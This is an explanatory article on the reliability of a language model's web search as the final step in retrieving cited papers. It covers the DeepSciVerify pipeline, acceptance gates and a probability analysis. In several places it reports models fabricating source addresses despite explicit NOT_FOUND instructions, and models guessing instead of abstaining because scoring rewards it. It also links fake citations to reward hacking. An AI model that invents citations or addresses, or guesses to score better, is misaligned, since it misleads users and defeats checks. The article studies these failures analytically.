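# Can a language model's web search be trusted as the last step in finding a document?

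## What a last-resort web search by a language model is

A language model is a program that generates text based on patterns in its training text. The main providers now let their models search the web. Some software that needs a particular document uses this ability as a last resort. It first searches scholarly databases, which hold structured records of papers, and asks the model to search only if they all fail. This fixed sequence of lookups, which stops at the first result the software accepts, is called a retrieval cascade. The model's web search at the end is called a fallback search.

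Suppose a program that checks citations has a sentence from a report and the title of the paper it cites, and needs the paper's full text to see whether it supports the sentence. The paper is "Nitrate in the Private Wells of a Farming County", published in a small regional journal in 2011. (The paper is invented, and the examples below also use it.) The program tries the web address in the citation and gets an error. It then tries arXiv, a server where researchers post papers; Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine with links to free copies; and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. None of them has the paper, so the program sends the title to a language model with web search and asks for a link to the full text. The pipeline in *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) ends this way. Its model must return the address, the file format, and whether it found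 the paper. The program then downloads whatever is at that address without a person looking at it first.

A last-resort web search is known-item retrieval, the task of finding one particular document from its title or description. It is stricter than ordinary searching. Someone who wants to learn about nitrate in wells could use any of a dozen pages, but a citation checker needs the cited paper, so returning a different page on the same subject is an error even if the page is good.

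### How the model arrives at an address

The provider's software runs the searches, since the model itself has no connection to the web. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes the sequence. The model reads the request and determines whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, and Anthropic's servers run the query and place the results in the model's context, which is the text the model works from as it writes. Each result includes an address, a title, the date of the site's last update and some content. The model may then write more queries before it writes its answer. Google describes much the same steps for its Gemini models.

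Opening a page is a separate step from searching. OpenAI's documentation lists searching, opening a page, and looking for something within a page as three different actions. Only its reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, can do the last two. Anthropic offers page-opening as a separate tool that the developer has to add. A last-resort search can therefore return the address of a page that the model picked because the title and excerpt looked right, but never opened.

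In many set-ups, the model can answer without searching. All three companies describe such interfaces, although Anthropic lists an explicit request to search as one of the triggers for a search. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can also write code that filters the results before it reads them, and a filter that is too narrow could remove the right page.

A false address can enter at the last step, when the model writes the answer. If a program asks for an address in a field of the answer, the model generates that address piece by piece, like the rest of its text. If the right address is in the context, the model will probably copy it correctly, but nothing in the process of generating text guarantees that. PubMed Central, for example, numbers its articles, so one wrong digit can lead to a different paper. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting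 a model to a database is not enough, because the model may still fabricate or corrupt bibliographic data while it processes the results.

The request can also lead the model to construct an address instead of copying one. Suppose the search turns up the journal's abstract page for the nitrate paper, but the program has asked for a direct link to the PDF. On arXiv, the address of a PDF follows from the address of the abstract page by a simple rule, so a model that rewrites one into the other will get it right. A small journal may give its files arbitrary numbers, in which case the rewritten address looks plausible but leads nowhere. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suggest that in systems that run many searches and write long reports, the model may similarly blend patterns from the pages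 it retrieved into an address that does not exist. They could not test this hypothesis without access to the systems' internals.

A model can also draw on parametric memory, which is what it recalls from training without looking anything up. Web addresses occur throughout training text, and a model can write many of them without searching. *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (2023) turned this into a retrieval method, in which a model receives a question and writes out addresses of pages that might answer it. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) extends the idea by training models to name web pages directly from a query. Each page has its own identifier made of two special tokens (a token is the unit of text a model generates), so the model does not spell out addresses. The model in a fallback search has no such set of identifiers, so it spells out the address, and it can do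 this for any title, including that of a paper that doesn't exist. Papers missing from several databases are also often obscure, and probably left little trace in the training text. Memory is then a poor substitute for a search result, but the model can still use it to produce an address that looks plausible.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all return source citations in fields separate from the model's text, and OpenAI can also return a list of every address the model consulted. A pipeline could check the address in the answer against that list. If the address is missing, the model probably didn't get it through retrieval. A match shows that the search returned the page, but not whether the page is the right paper.

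According to Anthropic's guide *Web fetch tool*, the company's page-opening tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or an earlier search result. Anthropic blocks addresses that the model composed itself for security, since they could carry private data to an outside server. The restriction is needed only because models can compose addresses, and it doesn't prevent a model from including a composed address in its final answer.

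Developers have reported that Gemini invents source addresses even with search switched on. In *Hallucinated URLs with grounding*, a thread on Google's developer forum, mjmak described asking Gemini about companies' fundraising. The prompt told the model to write its sources into the text and to return NOT_FOUND if no source existed. mjmak wrote that the answers were often correct but the source addresses were invented. In a second thread, *Gemini fabricating URLs, even with search grounding*, a user reported addresses for nonexistent reports at organisations where it would have made sense to look. These two complaints show that the problem occurs, but audits are needed to measure how often.

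### Why a failed search looks like a successful one

Some database lookups can show that the database has no record of a paper. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent code for a publication, and a database either holds a record under that code or does not. A search engine instead scores pages against the query and returns the few that score highest, even if none of them is the right one. A search for the nitrate paper might return a 2014 study of wells in the next county, a government fact sheet and a thesis on groundwater. All three share words with the title, and the list has the same form as one with the right paper at the top.

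According to *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), retrieval tools have a blind spot. They return their top results even when the index holds nothing that answers the query, so a miss "looks exactly like a hit".

According to Anthropic's documentation, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list. This does not count as an error, and it will seldom happen on the open web when the title is made of ordinary words. Actual errors are also easy to overlook. When a search fails because the program has sent too many requests, Anthropic's interface still returns the code for success and puts the error inside the body of the response. A program that reads only the code would treat the search as completed.

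The model therefore has to detect the failure by comparing the results with the title. If none of them fits, it should abstain, which here means reporting "not found". If it names the 2014 study instead, the program receives an equally well-formed answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that a fabricated citation looks just as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check.

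### The ways a result can be wrong

Three kinds of check can distinguish a good result from a bad one. A liveness check tests whether the address opens. An identity check tests whether the page is the document the program was looking for. A support check tests whether the document backs the claim it was cited for. An acceptance gate is an automatic test that a result must pass before the program uses it, and it may include any of these checks. The cases in the table range from an address that doesn't open to the right paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

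| What is wrong | Example | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The address never existed | The journal's real domain, followed by an invented file name | Liveness |
| The address is dead | The paper's page on a site the journal closed in 2016 | Liveness |
| The address opens a different document | The 2014 study of the next county | Identity |
| The document is right, but the version or the details are wrong | A draft with fewer wells in the sample, or the right paper with the wrong year | Identity, if it is strict enough |
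| The document is right but does not back the claim | The paper measured nitrate; the claim is about illness | Support |

A liveness check alone cannot separate the top two rows, since both addresses fail to open. Rao and colleagues separate them with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Their program requests each address and marks it as non-resolving if the server returns an error or the connection fails. It then looks for an archived copy. If there is one, the address is stale, meaning it once worked but is now dead. If there is none from any date, they class it as a hallucinated URL, an address the model produced that never existed. The archive has gaps, so a real page that it never saved would be wrongly classed as hallucinated. The difference matters to anyone repairing the result, because the archived copy of a stale page may contain the paper, while a hallucinated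 address gives no reason to think the paper was ever there.

Liveness checks also misclassify some pages, both live and dead. Many sites block automated visitors, so a page that opens for a person may return an error to a program. The crawler in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) had this problem when fetching pages that search-assisted models had cited, and the failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites. Because of such blocking, Rao and colleagues do not count a "forbidden" response as a dead page. Some servers return a success code along with the error message when a page is missing, so a simple check will count the page as live.

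A link may lead to the wrong paper, and a check that only tests whether the link opens will miss the error. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit of published biomedical papers, in which the suspected fabrications had plausible titles and author names that matched no real paper, but identifiers that led to real but unrelated papers. Near misses are harder to catch than unrelated papers. For example, a correction or retraction notice usually repeats the title of the paper it concerns, so comparing titles may not catch the mistake.

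A preprint, the draft that authors post before a journal accepts their work, often has the same title as the final article but may have different numbers in it. It is good enough for many purposes but may not be for checking a claim about one specific number, so the identity check has to be as strict as the use requires. Anthropic's page-opening tool keeps stored copies and may return an older text than the one now at the address. The model may also find the right paper but report the wrong author or year, and a program that files the paper under those details passes the mistake on.

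The problem in the last row of the table usually comes from whoever wrote the report and chose the citation, not from the search. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that a citation can be bibliographically valid and still not fit the statement it accompanies. Detecting this requires checking the document's content. But a support check can't replace an identity check. If the search returned the 2014 study of the next county instead of the 2011 paper, a support check might find that the text backs the claim about nitrate, and the program would then report that the 2011 paper supports it.

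### Honest negatives, false finds and missed finds

An honest negative is a report of "not found" when the search did not locate the document. For example, if the nitrate paper exists only in print, the search might return three other papers on wells, and the model would report that it found no copy.

A false find is a search result that is not the document sought, either a real but wrong document or an invented one. For example, a model searching for a 2011 paper might return a 2014 study as though it were that paper.

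A missed find is a "not found" result for a document that was available. For example, a university library has a free copy of the nitrate paper, and the copy appears fourth in the results, but the model skips it because the library's page shortens the title.

The same result can be both an honest negative and a missed find. If the library's copy is online but the search engine never indexed it, the model's "not found" accurately describes the search result, but the program has still missed an available paper. Nobody can tell from the model's answer alone whether that has happened. A stale address does not fit any of the three categories well, since the model may have named the right document and the program still gets nothing.

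The two kinds of error are also recorded differently. A program can count its "not found" reports, and a person can look for those papers by hand. But the program logs a false find that passes the checks as a success.

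## A published pipeline that ends in such a search

DeepSciVerify, a citation checker that Sadeghi and colleagues published in May 2026, takes a claim and the paper cited for it and judges whether the paper supports the claim, contradicts it, or gives too little information to decide. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first compares the claim with the paper's abstract. If the abstract isn't enough to decide, the program fetches the full text, selects up to two passages that resemble the claim, and has an older model, GPT-4, decide from those. On the 91 test claims of SCitance, a benchmark of scientific claims and the papers they cite, the program got about 87% right, compared with 82% for the best model working from abstracts alone.

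Other citation checkers also search the web last. The verifier in *GhostCite* (2026) does this when the academic databases fail. *CiteCheck* (2026) has an optional search by a language model, and a model then compares the candidate with the citation. DeepSciVerify is useful to study closely because Sadeghi and colleagues publish both search prompts, the thresholds, and a count of what each source supplied.

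### The two cascades

The program first splits the citation into fields, since each field allows a different lookup. To get the abstract, it starts with the arXiv number, if there is one, and queries arXiv and then Semantic Scholar. If there is a DOI, it queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a large open index of scholarly works. If these exact lookups find nothing, it searches by title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed (an index of biomedical literature) and Crossref (the registry where most scholarly publishers record their DOIs). It then tries any web address in the citation. The last step is a web search by GPT-5.2.

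The cascade for full texts is the shorter one from the nitrate example, and it also ends with GPT-5.2.

The model gets the whole citation in the first search, for an abstract, but only the title in the second, for the full text. If a state agency had issued a report in 1998 under nearly the same title as the nitrate paper, the model would have no author or year to tell the two apart.

Both searches allow up to two retries, but the published settings do not show what triggers one. Retries do no harm if they follow only technical errors. If the program also retries after a "not found", a model that correctly reports finding nothing gets another chance to return something wrong.

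### What the prompts ask of the model

The prompt for abstracts begins with instructions that widen the search. The model should try the title, authors, year and any identifier, and consider preprints, theses and technical reports as well as journal papers. It should also allow for a paraphrased or garbled title in the citation. These instructions reduce the chance of missing the right document, but they also make it easier to accept a wrong one, because a model that expects an inexact title has a reason to accept a paper with a different title.

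But a list of critical rules follows, and the first allows the model to return only papers that it found on the web, at a working address that it visited or saw in its search results. This rule is meant to prevent answers from parametric memory, but it still permits an address that the model saw in the results and never opened.

The next rule forbids the model from copying the citation's own text and presenting it as a result. A model that has found nothing still has the citation's title, authors and year, which are most of what the answer form asks for. If it fills the form with these, the result looks like an excellent match. Comparing titles could not catch this, since the copied title is identical to the cited one.

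If no page in the results contains the publication, the model must return "found": false. If the output format had fields only for a title, an abstract and an address, the model could complete it only by making them up. The prompt adds that a negative result "is correct and expected when a citation cannot be located". This seems to be there because a model trained to be helpful may avoid an empty answer even when the format allows one.

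The model must also not guess or reconstruct a plausible abstract. It might find a paper's page but be unable to see the abstract, perhaps because the publisher hides it, and then write one based on the title. The title and address would both be right, so neither a liveness check nor an identity check would detect the invented abstract, and GPT-5.4 would then judge the claim against it.

Another rule is that the model should leave out any result it is not confident is the right one, which is meant to exclude real but wrong papers. The rule's success depends entirely on how well the model can judge its own matches. Finally, the prompt states that a negative result is much better than a fabricated match.

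The prompt for full texts shares two of these rules. The model must not guess or invent addresses, and it must return "found": false if it has no suitable link. Most of the rest is about whether a program can download the file, since an address that works for a person may give a program a login page. The link should lead to the paper itself, not an abstract page, and it should work without a login, a CAPTCHA or a script that must run in a browser. The model should prefer open repositories to publishers' sites, which often block automated downloads.

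The full-text prompt has no rule about leaving out a doubtful match and no statement that a negative result is expected. Its answer form has fields for the address and file format but not the document's title, so the program cannot compare titles unless it reads the file. The abstract search does require the exact title as it appears on the web, which a later check could use.

How far a model obeys such rules has to be measured. The developer mjmak gave Gemini a similar NOT_FOUND instruction and still received invented addresses. Only the tests that the program runs afterwards can stop a bad result.

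### How much the last search found

Sadeghi and colleagues ran both cascades on the 412 distinct papers in SCitance. The program accepted these results:

| Source | Abstracts | Full texts |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 192 | – |
| OpenAlex | 155 | – |
| Crossref | 44 | – |
| PubMed Central | – | 253 |
| Web search by GPT-5.2 | 0 | 80 |
| Nothing accepted | 21 | 79 |

The program obtained 391 abstracts, none of them through the model's web search, and 333 full texts. The web search supplied 80 of the full texts (24.0%), which raised the share of papers with a full text from 61% to 81%.

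The share of 24.0% understates how much the program relied on the model in the hard cases. The program tries PubMed Central, the only other source that supplied any full texts, before it uses the model. That left 412 − 253 = 159 papers for the model's search, which found an accepted document for 80 of them, or about half.

For some of the other 79, the model presumably answered that it had found no free copy. Some of those answers were right, because many papers exist only behind a paywall, but in other cases the model may have missed a free copy. It may also have returned an address that would not open or a file that the program rejected. The totals do not separate these cases, although the program's logs record each attempted step.

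Semantic Scholar supplied nothing in either cascade, which is odd because the program tries it so early. One possible reason is its limit on the number of requests. When Semantic Scholar refuses a request because of this limit, the program retries up to three times and then presumably moves on. If this happened often, some of the 159 papers reached the web search even though a database could have supplied them. Those papers would be easier to find than papers missing from the databases.

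The model may also have found some papers in places where the program had already looked. PubMed Central and arXiv come first and second in the prompt's list of preferred sources. If the model returns a result from PubMed Central after the program's lookup there failed, it could mean either that the model picked a different paper or that the lookup missed the right one. PubMed Central shows some articles as web pages without the XML file that the program requests, so the 80 probably include some correct papers that the lookup missed.

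The results for abstracts are harder to interpret. Judging by the order of the cascade, web search was the only step left for 21 papers, and it found none of their abstracts. The slowest abstract lookup took 9.13 seconds, including the earlier database searches. That leaves little time for a model to search the web, so the search may have ended early or not run at all in this test. Web search did contribute in a related system, CiteVerify, which Sadeghi and Khajavi describe in *Lab Notes*. Their organisation, FirstPrinciples, uses it to check machine-written physics reports. Web search supplied abstracts 151 times in one configuration and 48 times in a later one, where the earlier steps succeeded more often.

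The totals also allow a rough cross-check. The program ended with an abstract but no full text for 74 papers and with neither for 5, so 16 papers had a full text but no abstract. Some of these may be letters or editorials, which often have no abstract. For the rest, either the abstract cascade missed an available abstract or the full text belongs to another paper.

The last search also takes most of the time. Half of the full-text lookups finished within 1.96 seconds, but the mean was 12.49 seconds and the slowest took 97.76 seconds. If the papers from PubMed Central took about two seconds each, the other 159 averaged close to half a minute. These times include downloading and reading the files, and they are one reason the program looks up full texts only when the abstract isn't enough to reach a verdict.

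### What the gates let through

The acceptance gate for abstracts compares titles. The program drops common words such as "of" and "in" from both titles and computes

overlap = (content words of the cited title that also occur in the retrieved title) ÷ (content words in the cited title).

The pipeline accepts the result if the abstract is not empty and the overlap is at least 0.30. Sadeghi and colleagues say in one place that this check applies to candidates from the databases and in another that it applies to abstracts generally, so it is unclear whether the check covers the web search.

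A threshold of 0.30 is low enough to let the wrong paper through. In an invented example, the citation names "Effects of vitamin D supplementation on bone density in older women", and the search returns "Vitamin D supplementation and risk of falls in older men". Four of the cited title's eight content words (vitamin, D, supplementation and older) occur in the retrieved title. The overlap is therefore 0.50, and the program accepts a paper about a different outcome in a different group.

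Short titles are even riskier. "Nitrate in the Private Wells of a Farming County" has five content words, so two matches are enough. Any paper with "nitrate" and "wells" in its title would pass, including the 2014 study of the next county if its title has both words. Extra words in the retrieved title don't lower the score, because the formula divides only by the length of the cited title, so a correction notice that repeats the whole title scores a perfect 1.0.

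The threshold is low because titles are often garbled in citations, especially ones written by language models, and a strict gate would reject the right paper in those cases. But a loose gate does little more than confirm that the two papers share a subject, and search results nearly always share the subject of the query.

Full texts are checked differently. The document must yield at least 1,500 characters, and the text must not begin with a phrase such as "erratum", "retraction notice" or "author correction". Sadeghi and colleagues do not list a title comparison for full texts. The minimum length removes error messages and nearly empty pages, but it is only about 250 words, so an abstract page with a long abstract and a few menus could pass. The phrase check removes notices about a paper that might be mistaken for the paper itself, but only if the phrase comes first, and on a web page the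 site's name or menu may come before it.

Of the three checks, this gate performs the liveness check, with a minimum length, and one narrow part of the identity check. The 2014 study of the next county would pass it, as would almost any other complete paper. A fuller identity check would have taken little extra work at this point, because the program has already downloaded the document, the title is usually on the first page, and the other cascade has code for comparing titles.

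Later steps would catch some wrong documents. The program divides the text into chunks and keeps only those with a similarity score to the claim of at least 0.50. A paper on an unrelated subject would probably have no such chunks, but a wrong paper on the same subject would have several. GPT-4 then receives the selected passages together with the abstract, which in this test always came from a database. A mismatch between them might reveal the error. However, GPT-4's instructions make the passages the primary evidence and say that the abstract should not override them, so if the full text is from the wrong paper, GPT-4 is told to favor it over the correct abstract.

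### What nobody counted

Sadeghi and colleagues do not report how many of the 80 documents were the papers the program was looking for. The 80 are files that opened, were long enough and did not begin like a correction. At most 80 were therefore correct finds, and the true number could be well below that.

The accuracy of the whole system cannot fill this gap. Of the 91 test claims, only 30 went on to the full-text stage. If their papers resemble the 412, about six of the 30 verdicts rested on a document from the web search. The full-text stage got 22 verdicts right and 8 wrong, and Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the new errors to imperfect retrieval or imperfect reading of the evidence. Six cases are too few to tell these causes apart. A verdict can also be right when the search found the wrong paper, since two papers on the same treatment often agree.

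An audit would be a small job. The program logs the address of every document it accepts, so someone could open the 80 addresses and compare the title, authors and year on each document with the citation. Even if all 80 were right, the true error rate could be above zero, because with an error rate of p, the probability that 80 independent finds contain no error is (1 − p)<sup>80</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.037, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3.7%. If the audit found four wrong papers, the estimate would be 5% and the upper bound about 11%. A developer would learn much more from either result than from the yield.

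*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares citations written by language models with records in Crossref and Semantic Scholar. It labels a citation "existing" if the match score is 0.85 or more, "fabricated" if the score is below 0.60, and "unresolved" if it is in between. When the researchers checked 100 citations by hand, they agreed with the program on 75. A developer who looked only at the program's output would not have seen the disagreement. The researchers drew the sample in fixed groups, so the figure does not carry over directly to all citations.

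Even a perfect audit of the 80 would apply only to searches like these. SCitance consists of real papers, mostly biomedical, so each search had a right answer, even if it was behind a paywall. A checker for machine-written reports will also have to handle citations to papers that do not exist. The correct answer for those is "not found", and the test contains no such cases.

### Pipelines that leave a gap

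Some research pipelines treat an uncertain match as no match. For *EpiLens*, Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026) built a collection of 2,297 papers on disease outbreaks. When a reference had no DOI, their program sent its title, authors, journal and year to Crossref and ranked the results by title similarity. It assigned a DOI only if the best score was at least 0.85, and otherwise left the reference unresolved. Another program then looked for the PDFs. The researchers checked the failures and any suspicious files by hand, and recovered papers where they could.

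Their threshold of 0.85 can't be compared directly with 0.30, because the two programs measure similarity differently. The two vitamin D titles score about 0.80 on the measure that Perri and colleagues use, and 0.50 on DeepSciVerify's formula, so the program with the 0.85 threshold would only narrowly reject the pair. It would still accept some near misses. If the two titles differed only in "women" and "men", they would score about 0.98. A correction notice would score 1.0 on this measure too, because a pair gets the maximum score when one title contains all the words of the other. A high threshold on titles removes papers that merely share a subject, but a program needs the authors, the year or the text to distinguish papers with nearly identical titles.

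Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, dealt with the same problem when they built a benchmark for writing paper introductions. They needed the abstract and author names for each work a paper cites. A first lookup in Semantic Scholar found a match in most of the 59,619 cases. A second lookup, which accepted a record only if the title similarity was at least 0.85, matched another 775. The researchers left out the remaining 3,279 (5.5%), which matched nothing. They also removed 150 papers for which they could find no cited works.

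One missing reference among thousands hardly matters in a benchmark, but in a citation checker the missing paper is the one the user asked about. This is why a developer would add a web search at the end, but the program doesn't have to accept whatever the search returns. It could return a doubtful document labeled "unresolved" and let a person decide.

Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure, have a standard way to report such gaps. Most follow PRISMA 2020, a reporting guideline with a diagram that tracks how many documents remain at each stage and includes a box for "reports not retrieved". Rethlefsen and Page (2022), in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, say this box should count every report the reviewers could not get for any reason, such as broken links or unanswered letters to authors. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* also lists unobtainable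 reports among the numbers a review should give.

These numbers can be large. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of methods for improving code written by language models, sought 1,777 reports and excluded 687 (39%) as not retrieved. Kadam did not assess any of the 687 from the abstract alone. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching, could not obtain 527 of 1,484 records (36%). They classify these as access failures and keep them separate from the studies they read and found unsuitable.

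DeepSciVerify also reports its failures, which are fewer, at 19% of full texts, though the difference in subject makes the rates hard to compare. However, its three verdicts seem to miss the distinction that Eicher and da Silva draw, because none is for a paper that the program could not get. When the full text is missing, the claim presumably keeps the verdict "not enough information", which a claim also gets when the program has read the full paper and the paper does not address it. A user checking a citation would need to know which of these happened, because a missing paper means someone should find it, while a paper that does not address the claim means the report's author should find a better source.

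A "not retrieved" count includes every document the reviewers failed to obtain, even if someone else could have obtained it. Eicher and da Silva acknowledge that they have no complete log showing that they tried every route, from university repositories to interlibrary loan, for each of the 527 records. Some of these documents could probably have been found.

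## What probability theory says about trusting the last step

By the time a pipeline runs a web search, the databases have already supplied the papers that are easy to get. The remaining requests are for papers that are obscure, behind paywalls, available only in print, or don't exist. The same model can therefore do well on ordinary requests and much worse on those that reach the last step.

### How the earlier steps change the mix

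Suppose a program receives 1,000 requests, and for 950 of them a usable copy of the paper is somewhere on the open web. The databases supply 917 of the 950. The web search then gets the other 83 requests, and only 33 of those are for a paper with a copy to find. The share of findable papers has dropped from 95% to 40%. (This assumes that the databases never return a wrong paper.)

The drop gets larger as the databases get better. If they had supplied only 760 of the 950 findable papers, the search would have received 240 requests, 190 of them (79%) for findable papers. Adding another good database improves the pipeline as a whole but lowers the share of findable papers among the requests that reach the model.

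Selection also affects the 33 findable papers that remain, because the databases missed them all. The citation may garble the title, or the only copy may be on a department's old website. Either problem would make a paper harder for a model to find too, so the model's success rate is probably lower on these papers than on ordinary ones.

### The chance that a "found" is right

The calculation needs four rates:

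- π is the share of requests for which the right document can be found.
- s is how often the model returns the right document when it can be found.
- w is how often the model returns a wrong document when the right one can be found.
- f is how often the model returns something anyway when the right document cannot be found.

The chance that a returned result is right is then

πs / (π(s + w) + (1 − π)f).

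The numerator is the share of all requests that end with the right document, and the denominator is the share that end with any result. The table shows what happens to 10,000 requests at invented rates of s = 0.90, w = 0.03 and f = 0.30.

| Outcome | Ordinary requests (π = 0.95) | Requests that reach the last step (π = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Right document | 8,550 | 3,600 |
| Wrong document, right one available | 285 | 120 |
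| False find, right one not available | 150 | 1,800 |
| **Share of finds that are right** | **95%** | **65%** |
| "Not found", right one available | 665 | 280 |
| "Not found", right one not available | 350 | 4,200 |
| **Share of "not found" that are missed finds** | **66%** | **6%** |

The rates are the same in both columns, but at the last step about one find in three is false. Nearly all of those errors come from requests that had no right answer, so f matters far more than w. If f fell from 0.30 to 0.05, the share of finds that are right would rise from 65% to 90% at the last step. On ordinary requests it would rise only from 95% to about 97%, so a test on ordinary requests could easily miss the improvement.

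An acceptance gate can have a similar effect. Suppose it removes 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones. At the last step it would reject 180 right documents and leave 3,420 right ones and 384 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted results would be right. The 80% is also invented, and a real gate may do worse, particularly if the wrong results are near misses like the 2014 study of the next county.

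The formula also shows why a search's yield is a poor measure of its accuracy. In the test by Sadeghi and colleagues, the web search supplied an accepted file for 80 of 159 papers, or about 50%. The calculations here keep s and w at their invented values and assume that all the rates describe results that have passed the program's checks. If f is 0.30, a yield of 50% implies that about 32% of the papers were findable and 58% of the files were right. If f is 0.05, the same yield implies that 51% of the papers were findable and 92% of the files were right.

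### "I did not find it" and "it does not exist"

The chance that a "not found" hides a findable document is

π(1 − s − w) / (π(1 − s − w) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Selection makes the model's finds less trustworthy but its negatives more trustworthy, because there is more often nothing to find. But the 6% in the table depends on a good search. If s falls to 0.57 because the leftover papers are hard to find, the model has missed a findable document in about 28% of its negatives.

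A failed search is evidence that a document is absent only to the extent that the search would have found it if it were there. With s = 0.90, the model reports "not found" for 70% of the unfindable documents and 7% of the findable ones, so a "not found" report multiplies the odds of absence by ten. With s = 0.57, the figures are 70% and 40%, and the report multiplies those odds by only 1.75. Repeating the search may add very little, because a second query to the same search engine will miss any page the engine never indexed.

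Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of knowing when to stop. Their test, *DeepSearchQA*, has 900 research questions for models that run many searches. A model gets no signal that its search is complete, so it has to distinguish something it has not found yet from something that does not exist. The paper calls these absence of evidence and evidence of absence.

A citation checker has a further problem, because a paper can exist without a free copy. Suppose the 6,000 unfindable documents in the right-hand column are 4,000 real papers with no free copy and 2,000 invented references. If f is the same for both, the 4,480 negatives consist of 280 findable documents that the search missed, 2,800 real papers without a free copy, and 1,400 invented references. "Not found" is then right 94% of the time if it is taken to mean that no free copy is available, but 31% of the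 time if it is taken to mean that the paper does not exist.

The full-text prompt in DeepSciVerify accepts only free copies, so the model may answer "found": false even when its search results include the publisher's page with the paper's title and authors. A program that checks whether a paper exists should have the model look for any record of it, including an abstract page.

### When to accept a result

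Suppose a right document is worth b and a wrong one costs c, both compared with having no document. If a result has probability p of being right, accepting it is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

p > c / (b + c).

If a wrong document does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the program should accept only results that are more than 75% likely to be right. It should then reject the ungated finds, which are 65% likely to be right, and accept the gated ones, which are 90% likely. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50% and the program should accept both.

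These percentages are averages over many results. A page with the exact title, authors and year is much more likely to be right than one that shares three words with the title, so the program should apply the threshold to each result separately, using the information available about it.

Which error is worse depends on what the program is for. For a citation checker, retrieving the wrong text is worse than finding none, because the false verdict that follows can go unnoticed, while a missing text leaves a visible gap. A citation checker should therefore have a high threshold for accepting a result.

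A program that screens for fake references acts on a "not found" result. A false find lets an invented reference pass, but a missed find may lead the program to accuse an author of inventing a real paper. The same rule applies to the accusation, with b as the value of catching a fake and c as the harm of accusing someone wrongly. If c is nine times b, the probability of a fake must exceed 90%, so the 31% above is far too low. Asking a person to check does much less harm if the reference is real. If that harm is a tenth of b, the threshold is about 9%, well below 31%.

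A strict gate that helps the citation checker can hurt the screener, because the gate also rejects some correct documents. If the program records every rejected result as "not found", the share of "not found" records for which the document could have been found rises from 6% to 9% in the invented example.

### Why a model might guess

The acceptance threshold describes what the user wants. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model's own threshold ends up much lower because of how developers test and train models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

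Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gives at most partial credit. They argue that because developers choose and tune models by such scores, the models behave like students who guess in an exam. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human preferences. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and a model that learns to imitate their ratings learns the same preference.

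As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that the question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above t. This is the acceptance rule above with b = 1. They credit the general idea of penalising errors to earlier work, including a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to decide.

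Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, in which a model writes two answers and abstains if they disagree. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of right answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

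The researchers also stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A developer who writes in a prompt that a negative result is much better than a fabricated match, as Sadeghi and colleagues do, cannot assume that the model will adopt the right threshold for answering.

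### Whether the premises hold

The argument depends on a model having some signal of its own uncertainty, which better incentives could teach it to use. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a language model only continues patterns in text. In their view, a low probability for the next word shows that the pattern is rare in the training text, not that the model recognises a gap in its knowledge. Rewarding abstention would then teach the model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to say it.

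*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports an experiment that counts against the strong form of this claim. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that gave full marks for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and nothing for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another, mainly ones it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. It could have earned full marks by always abstaining, but it still answered many questions, so it must have had some usable signal of when it was likely to be wrong.

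Ackermann and Emanuilov also argue that reliable abstention needs a check outside the model. They report that their checker, which compares each claim with a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails, prevented all false answers in their tests. The argument for an outside check holds even if models do have a sense of their own uncertainty. But Ackermann and Emanuilov's checker would be hard to use in a fallback search, which starts only when the structured databases have failed.

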